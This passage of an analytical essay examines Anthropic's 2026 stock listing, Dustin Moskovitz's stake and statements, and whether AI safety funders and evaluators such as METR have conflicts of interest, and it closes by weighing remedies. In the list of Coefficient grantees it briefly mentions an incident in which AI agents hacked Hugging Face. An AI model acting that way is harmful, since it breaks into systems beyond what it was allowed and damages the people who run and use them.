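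Karnofsky's case is different because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. Companies have to disclose dealings of more than $120,000 in which a close relative of a director or top executive has a material interest, including the relative's pay, so Karnofsky's job falls under the rule if he earns more than that. FutureSearch notes that the final prospectus also includes his small holdings of options and stock units, which are forms of employee pay in shares, in his wife's total of 238 million shares. The prospectus therefore discloses the financial interest of Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, but not that of its main donor's nonprofit.

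### The listing and Moskovitz's statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock market debut ever. The company sold about $81 billion of shares to the public at $83 each. It sold another $26 billion privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Including the extra shares that the banks running the sale could buy, the total was nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of that.

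*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the company's valuation at its debut as $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell to $88.91 on the second. If the $1.5 trillion is based on the offer price, as the share counts suggest, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on 20 November.

Little of this wealth can reach charities immediately. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and FutureSearch puts the co-founders' wait at a year. Early investors often accept similar limits. If the nonprofit accepted them, it will also have to wait to sell, and the values in the table could change a great deal by then.

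In a statement to the Times for the day of the listing, Moskovitz said, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He added that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." According to the Times, he had made similar complaints on social media and had earlier fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as that organisation became more of a business.

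The first sentence agrees with what he told Politico in 2023. It is even weaker evidence of his motives in 2021, because he said it five years after the purchase, when he was unhappy with the result. It is also hard to reconcile with the plans for more capable systems that Anthropic announced with the Series A. Moskovitz may have expected a small lab that studied safety on models near the frontier and ended up owning shares in one of the leading AI companies. In the statement, he doesn't say when he changed his mind about the company, or whether he objected while he was a board observer.

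His call for a slowdown is more informative. If companies followed it, Anthropic's share price would probably fall, leaving less money for the nonprofit. He was arguing against the financial interest of his own philanthropy, but he risked little by doing so, because Anthropic had set the price of the offering the day before and one shareholder's opinion was unlikely to change its plans.

Zinner reports that Anthropic will use the proceeds of the listing for general purposes, including computing power, and that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due within a year of September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any limits on pace to apply across the industry. He also thinks its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, because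 it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Moskovitz asked for everyone to slow down, so he and Anthropic may agree about a joint slowdown. They would disagree if he thinks Anthropic should slow down first, and his statement can be read either way. The difference matters because a company can endorse an industry-wide limit without giving anything up while it waits for its competitors, but slowing down alone would mean leaving some of that $117 billion unspent.

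## The dispute over AI safety funding and Anthropic shares, 2025 to 2026

By the time Moskovitz called for a slowdown, critics had been attacking the link between AI safety money and Anthropic for more than a year. They often treat three accusations as one, though a good answer to one may not answer the others. The first is that Moskovitz and Tuna make money from policies that favour Anthropic. The second is that groups that depend on their grants, including some that evaluate Anthropic's models, benefit when the company does well. The third and broadest is that people across a whole movement expect Anthropic's new wealth to pay for their causes, which gives them a reason to be lenient with the company.

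### Personal gain

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic, rather than Moskovitz, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. (Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.) Dario Amodei replied that inaccurate claims about the company's policy positions had increased. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though he had his own conflict of interest as a partner in a venture firm that had invested in the company.

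*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, which backs the Trump administration's AI policy, puts Moskovitz at the centre. It describes a "pipeline" of money from effective altruist donors and Anthropic insiders to left-of-centre causes and AI regulation. Of the $43 billion, $37.8 billion has been promised but not yet given. That figure matches an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* of what the seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth were worth in early 2026. Transformer expected some of that money to go to causes such as malaria prevention. Bull Moose's summary is mainly about party politics and doesn't accuse Moskovitz of profiting from his shares.

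The strongest argument that Moskovitz gained personally has to combine the two attacks. He owned part of Anthropic from 2021 until early 2025. During those years his foundation paid for a large amount of AI policy work, including work by some of the people who promoted licensing in 2023. Any policy that raised Anthropic's value in that period made him richer, whatever his motives were.

His ownership and the grants are on record, but the claim that the policies raised Anthropic's value is an inference. California's SB 53, the best example of a law that Anthropic wanted, gives the critics little support. It requires more transparency from leading AI developers, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it. A company that already publishes its safety rules probably loses less from such a law than a rival that doesn't, but California passed SB 53 in the autumn of 2025, months after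 the couple gave up their shares.

Policy grants would also have been an odd way to make money. A $30 million programme would have had to raise Anthropic's value by 6% for the gain on a $500 million stake to cover the grants. If Levine's date for the transfer is right, the accusation of personal gain was already out of date when Sacks spoke.

### Grantees and the value of the shares

On 14 September 2026 Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), called for a congressional investigation of what he named the "Anthropic Network". He wrote that Good Ventures Foundation held Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, that they had grown in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. His main example was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and that Amodei had just proposed as an outside evaluator for Anthropic. Bass wrote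 that "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that METR's funders depend on the shares and that METR therefore could not risk hurting Anthropic.

Bass promised evidence in a follow-up post, but nobody has confirmed that Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares. His figure of $7.7 billion is close to the estimate that ignores dilution. A better estimate for May 2026, which accounts for dilution, is about $5.3 billion. If the foundation's other assets kept their June 2024 value, the shares would have been about 40% of its total assets, and just under half even using Bass's figure.

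His claim about METR has less support. METR writes that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. It names more than a dozen funders, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. But the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, such as one at Longview Philanthropy, whose donors METR doesn't name. Money from Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore have reached METR indirectly, though this is speculation.

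The list does support a weaker version of Bass's argument, but about different investors. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt and his wife, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations mainly guide Jaan Tallinn's giving. Schmidt and Tallinn both bought shares in Anthropic's Series A. Some of METR's funding is therefore linked to early Anthropic shareholders, though this doesn't mean that Anthropic itself funds METR.

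Better examples of dependence on Coefficient Giving are easy to find:

- Redwood Research, an AI safety group, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. OpenAI brought it in to help analyse an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.
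- Epoch AI, which measures the abilities of AI models, received $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.
- Transformer, which covers AI policy, tells its readers that Coefficient is its main funder.

Bass didn't mention one problem with the Redwood case. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, donors with a philanthropic interest in Anthropic helped pay for an inquiry into its main rival, OpenAI. A conflict of interest could make an evaluator harsh on OpenAI as easily as lenient toward Anthropic, though there is no evidence that it had either effect here.

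How much a grantee would lose by hurting Anthropic depends on how its funder responds. Suppose Good Ventures Foundation holds $7.9 billion of Anthropic shares and the same amount in other assets, and pays an evaluator $10 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%, the foundation loses about $395 million, or 2.5% of its assets. The evaluator would lose $250,000 if the foundation then cut every grant by 2.5%, but all $10 million if the report annoyed the foundation enough to end the grant.

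So a single grantee has little reason to protect the share price, but good reason to care whether its funder would resent a critical report. Moskovitz's public complaints about Anthropic make that resentment less likely. The people who run a foundation have a stronger incentive to protect the share price, since they would bear the whole $395 million loss.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman makes the argument without relying on any one grant. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He borrows METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether an outsider who knew everything would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were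 called "Carboniferous Giving". The comparison is loose, because most of Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and he never ran Anthropic, but the test is fair.

Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes to charity, and answered that the problem was the structure and how it looks, not anyone's intentions. Moskovitz's transfer of shares to a nonprofit may have made the structural problem worse, because groups hoping for grants can count on those shares more than on his earlier promise.

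METR's ties to Anthropic itself are better documented than any tie to Moskovitz. Anthropic lets METR use its models for free and, since October 2026, has given it employee-like access to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one evaluator on METR's pre-listing assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by Anthropic, or fears losing access to it, has a more direct reason to be lenient than one whose donor is funded by an Anthropic shareholder.

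### A movement that expects Anthropic's money

Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have made the broadest accusation, mostly about their own side. One commenter thought a movement could have a conflict of interest if its members believed their allies held vast wealth in one company and would spend it on the movement's goals. It might soften its criticism of Anthropic, be especially harsh on OpenAI or bias its policy proposals. People might also keep quiet because they thought a funder would mind, even if the funder wouldn't. The commenter compared this to asking effective altruists for a neutral opinion of Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

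A longer essay on the forum in 2026 argued that if thousands of Anthropic employees give to groups whose work fits their view of AI safety, those groups will grow and groups that want to stop or restrain the company will not, even if nobody orders it. The essay compared this with drug companies paying for research on their own products, which is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

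Moskovitz's stake is small compared with the seven founders' pledges. On 20 November 2026, 80% of Daniela Amodei's holding alone was worth about $17 billion, roughly double the best estimate for Moskovitz's shares. Some employee money is already reaching evaluators. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of the evaluator's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions.

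Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers. An evaluator could therefore own no shares and still depend on donations from people who do.

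The pledges and Transluce's percentages are on record. The claim that the prospect of this money changes what people say or fund is an inference, and there is little evidence for it. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a funder could also turn her group down because it thinks protests don't work, and the refusal alone doesn't show which reason is right.

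The forum essay did make predictions. Its author would consider the worry confirmed if, within five years, Anthropic shares provided more than about 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding and groups that had recommended binding limits on AI companies grew more slowly than the rest. The author would concede being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Slow growth would be ambiguous, since groups can fail to raise money for many reasons, but the funding shares can be measured.

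### Coefficient Giving's reply

In an interview published in September 2026, Smith asked Alexander Berger about the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger said it was "definitely not", and that he didn't think it had "the same personal stakes" as others in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI. He added that Coefficient shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation and that the two chose some of the same causes. When Smith asked how big Coefficient might become after the listings, Berger said he had almost no idea, because Anthropic's donors were individuals.

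The denial is accurate about Coefficient's past funding, most of which has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new wealth. Berger didn't discuss the Moskovitz shares in the interview, so his answer doesn't settle whether the couple's future grants depend on Anthropic's share price.

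Berger's point about timing is stronger. He says Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when it seemed weird to most people. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Anthropic was not founded until 2021. This is a good answer to Bass's suggestion that the network sells a problem in order to sell the solution, because the funder was worried before it had anything to sell. But it doesn't rebut the claim that later grants drifted in Anthropic's favour, since a funder that starts with sincere beliefs can still acquire a conflict of interest.

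### What public criticism can prove

Some people who had taken the money have attacked Anthropic in public, so it did not simply buy silence. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

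*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the centre "joined" a coalition. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre, so it did at least some of the organising.

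The centre used to be a substantial grantee. Open Philanthropy recommended at least four grants to it, worth about $12.5 million altogether:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | General support | $5,160,000 |
| February 2023 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes | $1,433,000 |
| April 2023 | General support | $4,025,729 |
| October 2023 | "Exit grant" | $1,866,559 |

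The centre's attack is awkward for the Bull Moose Project, which lists the centre among the organisations that serve the donors' interests. But Open Philanthropy expected the exit grant to cover about a year of operations, so the money should have run out long before November 2026, and the centre had no known grant from Moskovitz and Tuna to lose. The attack shows that taking the money didn't buy lasting loyalty, though it is much weaker evidence about groups that hope to have their grants renewed.

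Other signatures fit less well with the claim that the network is captured. Mark Nitzberg signed as executive director of the Berkeley centre that the 2016 grant helped launch. Geoff Ralston, whom METR thanks as a donor, also signed, as did Nate Soares, with whom Tallinn had discussed his investment in 2021. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed a month after Anthropic announced early talks with his company about evaluating its models. Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

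The criticism goes well beyond the statement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, who co-founded the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Bak-Coleman uses Guidelight as an example of the close connections between evaluators, AI companies and effective altruist charities, but these connections evidently don't stop people from criticising Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it wanted AI companies to compete on safety and that it remained true to its vision.

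All this is strong evidence against general silence, but it can't rule out partial silence, because nobody can count the reports that people toned down or the proposals they never sent. Suppose 40 organisations would criticise Anthropic if money were no concern, and 25 actually do. The public would see a lively debate and couldn't tell the other 15 from groups that think Anthropic is doing well.

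A better test would compare groups that depend on Coefficient with similar groups that don't, and check whether they differ in how they treat Anthropic and its rivals. It would also require the applications that Coefficient rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. Without those, Elmore's accusation is neither proved nor refuted.

### Remedies and their costs

Naming the nonprofit that holds the shares would be the least burdensome remedy. The couple would lose some privacy, and the nonprofit would probably get more requests for money and more attacks. But outsiders could check Bass's claim and see whether the same organisation pays any evaluators, although any conflict of interest would remain. Several other remedies also depend on naming the nonprofit, since a grantee can't disclose its funder's shares if it doesn't know about them.

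Disclosure costs grantees little money. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies' staff, and Epoch lists each donation of $70,000 or more with its date. METR names donors but not amounts on its funding page. None of these disclosures covers what the donors own. Bak-Coleman lists donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies as one of the gaps in AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluators set for independent evaluations. The main drawback of disclosure is that readers may dismiss sound work because of who paid for it. The forum commenter thought that disclosure would force effective altruists to prove they were unbiased, which is hard in a technical field.

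Recusal works well for staff. Coefficient's policy can remove an employee from a grant decision and bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. Recusal is much harder to apply to the people who supply the money. Moskovitz and Tuna could hand decisions about evaluators to an independent panel and promise not to overrule it, but they would lose control of giving they care about. The panel would also need experts, and many of the best-informed people in AI safety have friends, former colleagues or a spouse at an AI company. Bak-Coleman describes a partial solution that American heart associations use for their medical guidelines, in which experts with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

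Selling the shares is the only one of these remedies that would end the nonprofit's own interest in Anthropic's share price, though it would not affect the much larger sums that Anthropic's employees may give. If the holder is a private foundation, it would owe federal tax of about 1.4% on the gain, or roughly $110 million on $7.9 billion. It might have to wait until 2027 to sell, and it would give up the hedge described earlier. But holding a single volatile stock is a risky way to fund long-term grants. Nolan reported on 28 November that Anthropic's market value had slipped to nearer $1 trillion, from about $1.76 trillion at its first close. At $1 trillion, a stake worth $7.9 billion on 20 November would be worth about $4.9 billion.

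Funding evaluators from other sources deals with both, but it is expensive. METR used to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, and capped them at half its funding, according to a fundraising post by METR's leader, Elizabeth Barnes. It now refuses these donations. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, because METR competes for researchers with the companies it evaluates. Under METR's current rule, Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue.

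Having companies pay evaluators directly creates a plainer conflict of interest than the one it replaces. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Government funding would leave evaluators exposed to changes of government, and Berger says that public AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. A pool that every large developer had to pay into would prevent any one company from choosing or dropping its own evaluator. But it would require a law or an agreement among rivals, and evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole.
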